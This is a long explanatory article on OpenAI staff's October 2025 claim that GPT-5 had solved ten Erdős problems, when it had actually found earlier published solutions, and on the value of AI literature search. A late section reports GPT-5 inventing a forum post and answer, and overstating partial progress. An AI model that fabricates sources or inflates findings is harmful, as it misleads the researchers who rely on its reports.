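# The October 2025 claim that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems

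## Erdős problems and what "open" means on Bloom's list

In October 2025, OpenAI employees posted on X that the company's language model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, which are mathematical questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996). The posts relied on an online list of these problems run by Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, where all ten were marked "open". Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found published papers he did not know of, and the posts were removed. Whether GPT-5 had solved anything depended on what "open" means on that list.

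### Erdős and his problems

Erdős wrote more than 1,500 papers and worked mainly in number theory, the study of whole numbers, and combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging finite collections. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts that he lived out of a suitcase for years at a time and stayed with friends. He posed thousands of questions in papers and in letters to colleagues around the world, and he offered cash prizes for solving many of them. Token prizes were $10 or $25, but prizes for problems he thought hard or important could reach thousands of dollars. A nonprofit foundation in Iowa still honours the prizes.

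The problems vary greatly in importance and difficulty. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and this "unit distance" problem occupied specialists for decades. Many others are curiosities. In Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says that most Erdős problems are individual questions whose solutions need not have broader implications. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, says their difficulty spans "several orders of magnitude", according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*.

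Prize money is only a rough guide to difficulty. Bloom chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting open problems for a test of AI systems, described in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*. His selection included many problems with no prize and left out some with large ones.

### How Bloom keeps the list

Bloom found it hard to keep track of which Erdős problems had been solved and which had just been forgotten. Others had made partial collections, such as the website *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, which covers open problems in graph theory, the study of networks of points and links. In early 2023 Bloom began a general list for personal use, gathered a couple of hundred problems and put them on a website, Erdős Problems, using code that ChatGPT wrote. Accounts differ on whether the site launched in 2023 or early 2024. Bloom hoped that modern techniques would solve the more obscure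 problems and leave a core of difficult, interesting ones.

Bloom selects the problems himself, and says in the site's FAQ that he aims to include all of the interesting ones, by a "personal and subjective" standard. A problem qualifies if Erdős put it on a stand-alone published list or offered money for it. It usually does not qualify if it is only a remark at the end of a technical lemma asking whether the bound can be improved. Some entries are other people's problems that Erdős liked and repeated. Bloom rewrites statements that are hard to follow and chooses the most sensible reading where Erdős was ambiguous.

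Readers send corrections by email or, since August 2025, post them in a comment thread under each problem. The threads attracted a community of professionals and amateurs who trade references and arguments. Bloom does not use AI to collect or transcribe problems because he thinks the site should stay a "purely human benchmark". He gave this reason in *the-story-of-erdos-problem-1026* (2025), a discussion on the chat forum for Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step.

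*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that the list held 1,105 problems on 31 October 2025, two weeks after the OpenAI posts, and that 685 of them were open. By 17 October 2026, the tracking page *Erdős problems in the AI era* showed 1,221 problems, with 645 open or otherwise unresolved. The number of resolved entries had risen by 156, but the list had gained 116 problems, so the open total had fallen by only 40.

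### What the label means

Each problem has a status. "Proved" and "disproved" have their usual meanings, while "solved" covers questions that call for something other than a yes or no, such as how large a certain set can be. In the narrow sense, "open" marks an unresolved problem that no finite computation could settle. *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* (Huschenbeth, 2026) points out from the site's colour scheme that two other labels also count as open. These are "falsifiable", for a problem that a single counterexample would refute, and "verifiable", for a problem that a single example would prove. These distinctions describe the logical form of a question and don't indicate how hard it is or how many people have worked on it.

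A problem listed as open is one for which Bloom knows of no published solution. By December 2025, each open entry carried a disclaimer saying that the status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website" and that literature unknown to Bloom might solve the problem in part or in full. Bloom advises anyone thinking of working on a problem: "Do not assume that an 'unsolved' problem is in fact unsolved." According to Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who wrote the part about the list in the paper by Bubeck and colleagues, "open" in practice roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one.

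An "open" label on Bloom's list is based on a search that found no solution, and that search may have been short. This is much weaker evidence than the proof behind a "proved" label, which anyone can read and check.

A published result that settles only a special case or a weaker form of a problem doesn't change the problem's label. Problem #143, for which Erdős offered $500, concerns sets of real numbers in which no whole-number multiple of one member comes within distance 1 of another. Erdős asked whether such a set must be sparse, and gave two precise versions of the question. Koukoulopoulos, Lamzouri and Lichtman proved in 2025 that the answer to one version is yes, but #143 stayed open.

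The label can also change without any new mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems moved from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, or between five and six a month. Some of those had been solved years earlier, and their labels changed only because somebody had found or verified the old proof. This was before AI systems played much part in the list.

### Hard, neglected and forgotten problems

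The label "open" therefore covers problems with very different histories. Some are hard problems that many people have tried to solve. One is the unit distance problem, #90 on the list, which was still open in October 2025 after numerous papers and partial results (an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture in May 2026). Another is #508, which asks how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, but nobody knows which. Solving a problem like these would be news in its field, no matter who did it.

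Other problems are open because hardly anyone has looked at them. Tao warned, The Decoder reports, that a problem left unsolved for 50 years has not necessarily resisted 50 years of effort, since many of the easier ones have had no serious study. Problem #1102, which dates from 1981, asks about sets of square-free integers, those with no repeated prime factor. Its page had no comments until October 2025, when Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-support company and nearly completed a master's degree in mathematics, left the first. By early November van Doorn had posted progress towards an answer, made without AI. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the problems AI has since solved were ones human mathematicians had forgotten until the website made them popular, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery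 with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), which describes running a Google system on 700 problems listed as open, likewise attributes the open status of the 13 resolved to "obscurity rather than difficulty".

The remaining problems are listed as open, but somebody has already published a solution to each that was then overlooked. The only work left is to find the paper and check that it answers the question.

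A reader of the list cannot reliably tell which sort of problem an entry is. Many partial results under a problem suggest serious effort, and so does a prize. But a bare page may mean that the problem is neglected or forgotten, or that Bloom has not yet filled it in. Visitors can mark a problem as looking difficult or tractable, but in early December 2025 nobody had done either for #143, which has a prize.

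### Why published solutions go missing

Sawhney had run into a forgotten solution long before GPT-5. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on what is now problem #490 and recommended it to other students at an informal meeting as a beautiful problem. It concerns two sets of whole numbers from 1 to N, A and B, chosen so that every pair of one member from A and one from B has a different product. Erdős asked whether the size of A times the size of B must then be at most a constant multiple of N²/log N.

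The bound is the best possible, apart from the constant. Let A be all the numbers up to N/2, and B the primes between N/2 and N. Each prime in B is larger than every number in A and so divides none of them. The products of a number in A and a prime in B are therefore all different, and there are about N²/(4 log N) of them. The remaining task was to show that no other choice of sets does substantially better.

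Endre Szemerédi had shown that in 1976. Erdős mentioned the proof in a survey before the proof was published, and called it surprisingly simple. Sawhney eventually found the paper. Its title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", does little to narrow a search because Erdős posed thousands of problems.

Solutions can be hard to find, both because titles are vague and because Erdős's problems are scattered across more than a thousand papers. An institute in Hungary had scanned many of these papers, but nobody had gathered the problems in one place before Bloom. Problem #339 comes from a 100-page paper published in 1980 by Erdős and Ronald Graham, which contains many other problems and has roughly 700 citations. The usual way to look for a solution is to go through the later papers that cite the original, which in this case means sorting through all of those citations. The numbers on Bloom's list don't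 help in finding older work, because no author could have used them before the list existed.

Readers can overlook a solution even when they have the right paper. Problem #1043 first appeared in 1958 alongside 15 others. Christian Pommerenke solved several of them in a 1961 paper, but dealt with #1043 in a brief comment between two theorems. The paper's reviewer for MathSciNet, the standard database of mathematical reviews, missed the comment, as did many readers. Most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper that Pommerenke wrote in German.

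Sometimes the solution is stated in different terms from the problem. Problem #515, from 1961, is about entire functions, which are functions of a complex number that a single power series describes everywhere. For any such function that is not a polynomial, Erdős asked for a path running off to infinity along which certain integrals stay finite. A theorem in a 1984 paper implies the answer, but it is about subharmonic functions, a broader class whose value at the centre of a circle is never more than their average around it. The logarithm of the size of an entire function is subharmonic, so the theorem applies. The paper mentions neither Erdős nor the problem, and a search for the integral in his question would probably not have found it.

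A solution can also be older than the question. Problem #707 is about Sidon sets, sets of whole numbers in which no difference between two members occurs twice. Erdős conjectured that every finite Sidon set can be extended to a perfect difference set, one whose differences give every non-zero remainder exactly once on division by some fixed number. For example, {1, 2, 4} is a perfect difference set for division by 7. The conjecture was one of his favourites, and he repeated it in over a dozen papers from 1976 on. In October 2025, *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) gave {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} as a counterexample. While preparing the paper, its authors found that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample three decades before Erdős first posed the problem. Hall could not have cited the conjecture, so following citations forward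 from Erdős's papers would not have led to him.

Scientific American notes that solving one of the more obscure problems is rarely worth a journal article and rarely earns citations, so a solution may appear only as an aside in a paper about something else. A 1981 paper answered #1089 in an offhand remark, and its authors seem not to have known that the remark settled an Erdős problem.

### The models and the people

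GPT-5 is a large language model that OpenAI released in August 2025. People could use it through ChatGPT, where it could also search the web. GPT-5 Pro, a version that reasoned for longer before answering, spent more than 17 minutes on one question in a mathematical test that Bubeck and colleagues describe.

Several of the people in the October exchange knew the list well. Bloom, who ran it, held a Royal Society fellowship and worked in arithmetic combinatorics, which combines number theory and combinatorics. Sawhney was then a mathematician at Columbia University and later took leave to work at OpenAI. Sellke had recently taken leave from Harvard to work at OpenAI. Tao, a Fields Medalist, contributed actively to the site's discussions.

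Sébastien Bubeck was an OpenAI researcher with a background in machine learning and optimisation. Kevin Weil was the vice president in charge of OpenAI's science programme. Demis Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind, a rival AI laboratory.

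## What OpenAI staff said GPT-5 had found, and how the posts were withdrawn

Three posts on X turned an accurate report of a literature search into a false report of new mathematics. Bubeck wrote the first on 11 October 2025. Sellke quoted it on 17 October, and Weil quoted Sellke within three hours.

### From "listed as open" to "previously unsolved"

Bubeck posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had just solved problem #339, which was listed as open, "by realizing that it had actually been solved 20 years ago". The first "solved" was a joke, as the end of the sentence showed. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) puts the word in quotation marks, which makes the joke more obvious. The text that readers copied into a discussion on the forum Hacker News, of which frontpage hosts a copy, has no such marks. eWeek dates the post to 12 October.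 Bubeck posted at 01:17 UTC that day, when it was still the evening of the 11th in the United States, so both dates are correct.

Sellke and Sawhney then ran similar searches on every problem listed as open. Sellke announced the results on Friday 17 October in a post that quoted Bubeck's and began "Update: Mehtaab and I pushed further on this." Sellke wrote that with thousands of GPT-5 queries "we found solutions to 10 Erdős problems that were listed as open", and gave the number of each problem. One of the ten was #339, which left nine new ones, and for #883 the solution covered only the second of two parts. Sellke added that GPT-5 had found "significant partial progress" on 11 other problems, which the pair had added to Bloom's website. For one of them, #827, the search had found a later paper that explained and repaired an error in Erdős's original argument.

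Everything Sellke wrote about the ten solutions was true, but the post was easy to misread. To "find a solution" can mean to locate one in print or to devise one. In mathematics it usually means the second, as when a student finds the solution to an exercise. Sellke's wording pointed to the first, since "this" referred back to Bubeck's post about literature search, and a problem "listed as open" might already have been solved if the list was out of date. A regular user of Bloom's site would probably have understood this, but a reader without that background might well not have.

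Bubeck posted again the same day, opening with "Science acceleration via AI has officially begun". The Decoder reports that this post again used the phrase "found solutions". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the claims of AI companies, writes in his essay *Erdosgate* that the post reached about 100,000 people.

Weil resolved the ambiguity incorrectly, writing that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", in wording preserved by Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down*. He added that the model had "made progress on 11 others" and that all of these problems had "been open for decades". Other OpenAI staff, including Boris Power, promoted the news.

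Weil's version differed from Sellke's in several small ways, all of which made GPT-5's achievement look larger. Sellke had described the problems as "listed as open" on a website. Weil called them "previously unsolved", so "found" could only mean that GPT-5 had devised the solutions, not located published ones. Sellke had also written "we found solutions" and mentioned the queries, which showed that two mathematicians were involved, whereas Weil wrote that GPT-5 found them. On the other 11 problems, Weil changed the progress GPT-5 had "found" to progress it had "made".

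The phrase "open for decades" was wrong too. Pommerenke had settled #1043 within three years of its first appearance in print. Problem #515 did stay open for more than two decades, but it was solved in 1984.

Some readers defended the wording. One argued on Hacker News that "found" does not mean "solved", and that the problems had been marked as unsolved. Another replied that if solutions already existed, the problems were not "previously unsolved", whatever "found" meant. The second reader was right, because Weil's post called the problems "previously unsolved", not "marked as unsolved".

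A better defence is that X shows readers a quoted post but not any post quoted within it. People who saw Weil's post could see Sellke's, but not Bubeck's remark about literature search, which Sellke had quoted. One Hacker News reader thought that Weil, having read the whole chain, had forgotten that others would see only part of it. This explains why so many people missed the context, but not what Weil wrote, because Weil later admitted to having misunderstood Sellke.

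### Bloom's reply and the reaction of rivals

Bloom, who owns the site, replied on X that the claim was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that GPT-5 had found papers that solved the problems, but that he had not known of them, and that "open" on his site meant only that he was unaware of a solution. Ha's TechCrunch report, *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (2025), identifies Weil's post as the one Bloom was criticising.

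The Decoder quotes Bloom's phrase as "a dramatic misinterpretation", but Sherwood News, eWeek and others have "misrepresentation". The difference matters because a misrepresentation is a false account, intentional or not, while a misinterpretation is a failure to understand.

Bloom accepted what Sellke and Sawhney had done but objected to how it was described. In a part of the reply that many reports left out, Bloom wrote that GPT-5's ability to search the literature was "already useful and impressive enough", with "no need to describe it as something it's not!" The Fortune newsletter *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) quotes this passage.

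Hassabis wrote "this is embarrassing", but reports differ on whose post he was answering. Nusca describes Weil's post, then Bloom's reply, then Hassabis's response to "the OpenAI post", which a reader would take to be Weil's. Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete "Embarrassing" Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*, also presents the remark as an attack on Weil. Will Douglas Heaven, in *How social media encourages the worst of AI boosterism* (2025), an article for MIT Technology Review, identifies it as a reply to Bubeck's post about science acceleration. Marcus also presents Bubeck's post as the one that drew the criticism. Hassabis was probably answering Bubeck, since Heaven's account is the most specific.

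Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards", a pun on Shakespeare's "hoist with his own petard", which means blown up by his own bomb. Yuchen Jin, a co-founder of the computing company Hyperbolic Labs, called for better peer review of claims that AI has made discoveries in science or mathematics.

### The deletions and the explanations

Weil admitted the mistake the same day, writing in reply to a critic, "I actually misunderstood @MarkSellke's original post, embarrassingly enough." Weil still called the result "very cool" but described the wording of the post announcing it as "not the right words", and planned to delete the announcement because it was too late to edit it.

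According to the timestamps encoded in their X post IDs, Sellke's update went up at 16:42 UTC and Weil's admission at 19:36 UTC. Weil therefore read Sellke's post, misreported it and conceded the error in under three hours. He had already admitted the mistake by Saturday, although several outlets described it as happening over the weekend.

Bubeck deleted the "science acceleration" post on 18 October and apologised, explaining that the wording had seemed clear. The following week Bubeck published a long post about a single example. Marcus quotes its opening, in which Bubeck conceded that the earlier posts had "created a lot of unnecessary confusion". Bubeck went on to write that the excitement was "not about AIs discovering new results on their own" but about tools that help researchers find and connect existing knowledge far faster than they otherwise could.

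At the end of the long post, Bubeck wrote that the 11 October line about solving a problem by realising it had been solved was "obviously meant as tongue-in-cheek", but that "this moment calls for a more serious tone". It was an odd line to apologise for, since the 11 October post was the clearest of the series. The trouble had come from the later posts, which left out the fact that the problems had already been solved.

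### Deceit, carelessness or misreading

Some readers on Hacker News called the false claim a lie and pointed out how much money OpenAI stood to gain from appearing close to a scientific breakthrough. Others thought it was an honest mistake that the company's critics had seized on. The evidence is different for Weil and for Bubeck.

Weil's statement was false on any reading, but his explanation that he had misread Sellke's post is believable. The post was easy to misread that way, and Weil attached it to his claim, including the problem numbers that would let anyone check. Someone trying to deceive would have had little reason to do that. Weil also conceded the mistake quickly and did not try to defend the words "previously unsolved".

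The carelessness is harder to excuse, because Weil ran OpenAI's science programme. Ten new solutions to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades would have been one of the most important results in the history of AI up to that point. Sellke also worked at OpenAI, so Weil could have settled the matter with one message to him. As one Hacker News reader argued, someone in Weil's position should have recognised how large the claim was and therefore checked it.

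The post of 11 October shows that Bubeck knew GPT-5 had been searching the literature. The Decoder criticised him for choosing the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" even though he knew what the model had contributed. Marcus was harsher about the explanation Bubeck gave on 18 October, writing "I don't know anybody who believes his retrenchment."

The same post is also the best evidence in Bubeck's favor. Six days earlier he had told the same followers that the solution to #339 was 20 years old, and Sellke's update pointed back to that statement. Someone with this history in mind could easily assume that readers would take "found solutions" to mean finding existing ones, since people often overestimate how much of a conversation others have followed. Deception would also have been a poor plan, since Bubeck had already made the truth public under his own name.

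Marcus relies partly on past claims by OpenAI and Bubeck. He recalls that OpenAI announced in 2019 that a robot hand had "solved" the Rubik's cube, a description he considered misleading and the company declined to correct. He also notes that Bubeck was first author of *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on GPT-4 that Marcus regards as oversold. This record is a good reason to check later claims closely, but it is weaker evidence of what Bubeck meant by one phrase in October 2025.

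On balance, Bubeck's fault was writing a post that was foreseeably ambiguous. Adding the words "in the literature" would have removed the ambiguity. The post opened by announcing a new era in science, which encouraged readers to take "found" in its stronger sense. Bubeck may well have believed that faster literature search deserved such an announcement, as the long post argued, but most readers could not have known that he meant literature search.

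A few readers partly blamed Bloom's list. One objected that mathematicians normally call a problem open when nobody has solved it, not when a particular person doesn't know the solution. That criticism of the label is fair, and the label did help to mislead outsiders. But it doesn't excuse Bubeck, who had explained on 11 October that a problem could be listed as open when it already had a solution.

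Heaven looked beyond the individuals and argued that social media rewards claims of this kind. The October posts partly fit that argument, since a short post with an exclamation mark spreads further than a careful one, and each person who passed the news on had a reason to make it sound more exciting. But X also made it easy for Bloom, the person best placed to refute the claim, to reply directly, and he did so within hours.

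### How the press told it

Most reports appeared between 18 and 22 October and treated the affair as a humiliation for OpenAI. Several corrected Weil's exaggeration but also exaggerated. In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had "scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". Landymore concluded that all ChatGPT seemed to have done was "copy someone else's homework".

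Both descriptions attribute to GPT-5 a false claim about who found the answers, which Weil had made. GPT-5 had pointed Sellke and Sawhney to papers by other people and had not presented the answers as its own.

Other coverage separated the claim that GPT-5 had solved the problems from its usefulness for searching the literature. Nusca thought GPT-5 had done "a fantastic job" of finding solutions that others had worked out. eWeek observed that it had found papers that even a specialist had missed, and The Decoder complained that the quarrel was overshadowing a useful research tool.

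### The corrected count

OpenAI published a fuller account on 20 November 2025, in a paper by Bubeck and colleagues, including Weil, Sellke and Sawhney, the others at the centre of the episode on the OpenAI side. The paper credits GPT-5 with "locating previously published solutions to 10 problems not previously marked as known", which rules out the October reading that GPT-5 had solved the problems itself. The ten are the same as in Sellke's post, and #883 again counts for only one of its two parts.

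Sellke had counted partial progress on 11 problems, and Weil had repeated the number, but the paper lists ten and says that the progress was "in the existing literature". It lists the eleventh, #1041, separately, as a case in which the search led to the correction of a misprint in the problem's statement on the website. The paper also says that GPT-5 was sometimes "overly enthusiastic" about the partial progress it found, but doesn't connect this with #1041.

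| | Sellke, 17 October | Weil, 17 October | Bubeck and colleagues, 20 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten problems | "found solutions"; "listed as open" | "found solutions"; "previously unsolved" | located "previously published solutions" |
| Other problems | partial progress found on 11 | progress made on 11 | partial progress located for 10; one misprint corrected |

The paper also separates the two senses of "found", putting the ten solutions in a chapter on literature search and Problem #848 in a chapter on new results. For #848, GPT-5 contributed an idea that, together with earlier suggestions from people on Bloom's site, allowed Sawhney and Sellke to settle it.

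On 20 May 2026, seven months after the October posts, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The news report *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) added "for real this time" to its headline and retold the story of Weil's deleted post. OpenAI had prepared this announcement differently. Quanta Magazine reports that the company released the proof with a companion paper in which nine mathematicians discussed whether the proof was correct and why it mattered, and gave their own simplified version.

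## What GPT-5's literature search did and what it is worth

The search began one evening in October 2025, when Sawhney was browsing Bloom's list and came to #339, which looked too easy and resembled conjectures he had seen before. Scientific American reports that in such cases he used to search Google until he found a reference. This time he gave the problem to ChatGPT, which pointed him to a paper that solved it. He then contacted Sellke, and together they searched for solutions to the rest.

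### How the search worked

Sawhney and Sellke describe their method in the paper by Bubeck and colleagues. For every problem listed as open, they asked GPT-5 to find a published solution or, failing that, partial progress worth mentioning on the site. They gave it a link to the problem's page or a screenshot, and told it to search the internet even though the site marked the problem as open. The prompt contained no mathematical hints and did not vary with the subject.

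Sawhney and Sellke ran some queries by hand in ChatGPT and sent others through OpenAI's API and internal tools, which let them search for many problems in parallel. GPT-5 also filtered the answers to these bulk queries. Sellke put the total number of queries in the thousands, or several on average for each of the roughly 700 open problems. People then checked the references. Sawhney and Sellke expect that anyone using ordinary ChatGPT could have got similar results for a single problem, and they note that other visitors to Bloom's site had tried the same thing.

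The search found solutions to ten of about 700 problems, or 1.4%. That rate is a poor measure of the search's quality, because most of the problems probably had no published solution to find.

### Four problems and where their solutions were

Problem #339 is about sets A of whole numbers such that every sufficiently large number is a sum of at most r members of A, where r is fixed. The squares are one example, with r = 4, since every positive whole number is a sum of at most four of them. Erdős and Graham asked whether the numbers that are sums of exactly r different members of A must make up a share of the whole numbers up to N that stays above some fixed positive fraction as N grows.

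The answer to the problem was in one of the roughly 700 papers that cite a 100-page survey. GPT-5 Pro found it on the first query, from a screenshot alone, after people on Bloom's site had discussed the problem without finding it. A patient person could have found it by going through the citations, so here GPT-5 mainly saved time.

Finding the solution to Problem #515 required recognizing that a more general theorem covered it. The problem concerns integrals of |f|^(−λ) along a path to infinity, where f is an entire function and λ is any positive number. The 1984 paper that settles it proves a theorem about integrals of e^(−F), where F is any subharmonic function. When F = λ log |f|, e^(−F) equals |f|^(−λ), so the theorem answers Erdős's question.

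Wherever f is zero, log |f| drops to minus infinity, so the argument works only if the paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows that value. GPT-5 helped Sawhney and Sellke find the passages that showed it did. GPT-5 later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection on page 27, so somebody had noticed it before.

For #750, GPT-5 had to add a step of its own. The problem concerns graphs with infinite chromatic number, meaning that no finite number of colours is enough to give linked points different colours. Erdős asked for such a graph in which every finite piece looks almost two-colourable. GPT-5 settled a weaker form, in which any m points must include at least (1/2 − ε)m with no links among them, where ε is a small fixed number.

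A 1982 paper proves something slightly different. It shows that there are graphs of this kind in which any m points include at least (1 − ε)m that split into two groups, with no links inside either group. The larger group contains at least half of those points, or (1/2 − ε/2)m, which is more than enough. GPT-5 deduced this during the search without being asked. Sawhney and Sellke call the deduction easy, but it was not in the paper, so a search engine could not have found it. The full problem stayed open, and they counted the find as partial progress.

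The solution to #1043 was already in the literature but was hard to recognise. The problem concerns a polynomial f whose highest power has coefficient 1, and the set of points z in the complex plane where |f(z)| is at most 1. Erdős asked whether there is always a straight line on which this set has a shadow of length at most 2. When f(z) = z, the set is a disc of radius 1, and its shadow has length 2 on every line. The question was therefore whether another polynomial could give a set with a shadow longer than 2 on every line.

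In a side comment in a 1961 paper, Pommerenke took a five-pointed star from his earlier German paper, approximated it by a set of the required kind, and stated that even the set's shortest projection onto a line is longer than 2.386. He referred to a numbered problem in another paper but did not spell out that the answer to Erdős's question was no. A keyword search might have returned the 1961 paper without drawing anyone's attention to that sentence. GPT-5 picked it out, then translated and explained the German proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could check them.

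Sawhney and Sellke write that this work required "a genuine understanding of mathematics". The examples do show GPT-5 matching problems to theorems by meaning when the wording differed, and in one case filling a small gap. They don't show how much of this it worked out during the search rather than remembered from training.

### How reliable the search was

Sawhney and Sellke, who both had ties to OpenAI, said the references were generally accurate and easy to verify. They saw no case in which GPT-5 falsely claimed to have found a correct reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress.

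Those ties hardly matter for the ten solutions, since the papers are public and Bloom agreed that they solved the problems. The general claim about accuracy is harder to check, because Sawhney and Sellke do not say how many references they read or how many answers GPT-5 filtered out first. If the raw answers contained invented references, the filter may have removed them.

Bubeck and colleagues describe another case, in which GPT-5 did invent a source. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked it a question about error-correcting codes, and it wrote that one of them had already posted the question on a web forum and received an answer. Neither claim was true. They had asked for a mathematical result, not a reference, so this doesn't contradict Sawhney and Sellke's clean record. But that record applies only to a search with a filter and human checks, not to everything GPT-5 writes about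 the literature.

A public wiki started by Tao lists AI contributions to Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Tao co-wrote, counted the wiki's entries. As of 30 June 2026, the date of its last data, the wiki had 84 records of AI literature searches, covering 77 problems. It also had 61 records of AI working on a problem largely alone and 132 of people and AI working together.

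The 84 records can't be counted as 84 solutions, because the category includes searches for related work as well as for full answers, and the wiki as a whole mixes complete, partial, incorrect and unverified results. Scientific American reported in early 2026 that AI had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October, mostly through literature search. The wiki only weakly supports "mostly", since even by the end of June it had literature searches for just 77 problems, some of which may have produced no solution.

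The wiki can't be used to calculate a success rate either, because its contributors choose what to enter and, as Jiang and colleagues point out, it gives no total number of attempts. People who get nothing useful from a chatbot often don't report it. The Decoder reports Tao's warning that negative results rarely get published while positive ones go viral. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven kept a database of AI attempts to solve Erdős problems, including failures, and found a success rate of only 1–2%. Although that rate is for solving problems rather than finding papers, it shows how many failures a list of successes can leave out.

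Sawhney and Sellke's search is better evidence in this respect because it covered every open problem, so the ten solutions come from a known total. The number of published solutions that GPT-5 missed is unknown, but later discoveries show that it missed some. For example, Erdős himself had answered #333 in a 1977 paper, but according to Quanta Magazine the problem was still listed as open at Christmas 2025, two months after the search.

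Feng and colleagues ran Google's system on 700 problems still listed as open and found that eight already had solutions in the literature. Bloom kept adding problems to the list, so some of the eight may not have been on it in October. If all eight were, GPT-5 had found ten of at least 18 published solutions, which is at most a little over half.

### The solution that the models missed

The clearest failure is #707, Erdős's $1,000 conjecture that every finite Sidon set can be extended to a perfect difference set. Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon, who wrote *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, did what they call a "reasonably deep literature search" before starting, but did not find Marshall Hall's 1947 counterexample. They later found it themselves, but none of the large language models they tried did, even when told that it existed.

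Hall's paper appeared in a famous journal, and Richard Guy's book *Unsolved Problems in Number Theory* cites it two sentences before stating Erdős's conjecture, so it was not obscure. Hall proved a theorem, remarked that many sets of the relevant kind therefore could not be extended, and gave {−8, −6, 0, 1, 4} as an example. Adding 9 to each number gives {1, 3, 9, 10, 13}, a counterexample in positive whole numbers.

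Alexeev and Mixon came across the remark by accident while looking for support for a different conjecture, about the finite geometries that correspond to perfect difference sets. They wondered whether Hall had made a mistake or relied on an extra assumption, since so many people had read the paper without noticing that it settled the question. To check, they had ChatGPT write a proof in Lean of Hall's counterexample and of one of their own.

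The answers to #707 and #1043 were both brief remarks in decades-old papers that other mathematicians knew. GPT-5 found the answer to #1043, but the models missed the one to #707 even with a strong hint. A user therefore has no obvious way to predict which forgotten solutions a model will find.

Models have improved a great deal since October 2025, and a current one might well find Hall's remark unaided. But #707 is no longer a fair test, because a model that searches the web can find Alexeev and Mixon's paper, which quotes the remark. The same goes for every solution on Bloom's list that people have since recovered. This makes progress in literature search hard to measure, because old failures would otherwise be the natural test questions.

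Measurements from 2026 are limited, and none of the tests and tools that Jiang and colleagues describe measures how often a model finds a published solution when there is one. PriorProof tests whether a proof's techniques occur in a dated collection of formal mathematics. Matlas and TheoremSearch are search tools whose coverage and ability to recognise equivalent statements remain uncertain. The third round of First Proof, a test of AI on research problems, scores attribution separately from correctness.

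Without such a figure, the evidence is mostly expert opinion, much of it favourable. François Charton, an AI engineer quoted by Physics World, says that language models "have proven their worth at literature search".

### What a failed search is worth

After the October search, Bloom, Tao and others began noting on the problem pages when GPT-5 or another model had searched for a solution and found none. Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate" that the solution is unlikely to be in print. Posting these failures also reduces the selection bias in the wiki.

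The more often a search finds solutions that exist, the stronger the evidence that a problem is unsolved when it finds nothing. Suppose that 18 of the 700 problems had published solutions and GPT-5 found ten. A failed search would then roughly halve the already small chance that a problem had been solved, from about one in 39 to about one in 86. The real numbers are uncertain, and any published solutions that nobody has found yet would make a failed search even weaker evidence.

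Repeating the search with other models helps less than it might seem to, because several models may miss the same paper if it is not on the web or uses unfamiliar vocabulary. Every model that Alexeev and Mixon tried missed Hall's remark.

First Proof ran into the same difficulty in its first round. Eleven mathematicians set ten problems from their unpublished work and tested them on language models to make sure no answers were already available. Scientific American reports that a solution to one of them soon turned up online anyway. Martin Hairer, who had set the problem, had forgotten that he had posted a partial proof on his website, and an internet archive had kept a copy.

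A GPT-5 search that finds no solution is still useful to someone deciding whether to spend a month on a problem, because searching takes little effort and sometimes finds solutions that a person would miss. But it is not enough evidence to announce that nobody has solved the problem before.

### Whether finding a solution counts as research

Bloom objected to the deleted posts, but he called the search useful and impressive. The search also served his aim of clearing obscure problems off the list. Sawhney and Sellke added nine solutions in the six days after Bubeck's first post. At the list's earlier pace of five or six status changes a month, nine would have taken more than six weeks.

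Each of these finds corrects the record, credits whoever solved the problem first, and spares others from solving it again. Sawhney and Sellke say that mathematicians, including Sawhney, had already wasted a fair amount of effort on Erdős problems with forgotten solutions.

The case against calling the search a research result is that it produced no new theorem. Pommerenke, for example, had already answered #1043 in 1961. The search may also have saved little effort, because many of these problems had gone unnoticed for lack of interest, and finding an old solution saves no time if nobody was working on the problem.

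That objection has less force when the search is part of a larger project. Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that it is a mistake to call a language model "just a search engine". He said a model had once or twice pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on. The search was valuable in those cases because the old result made a new proof possible.

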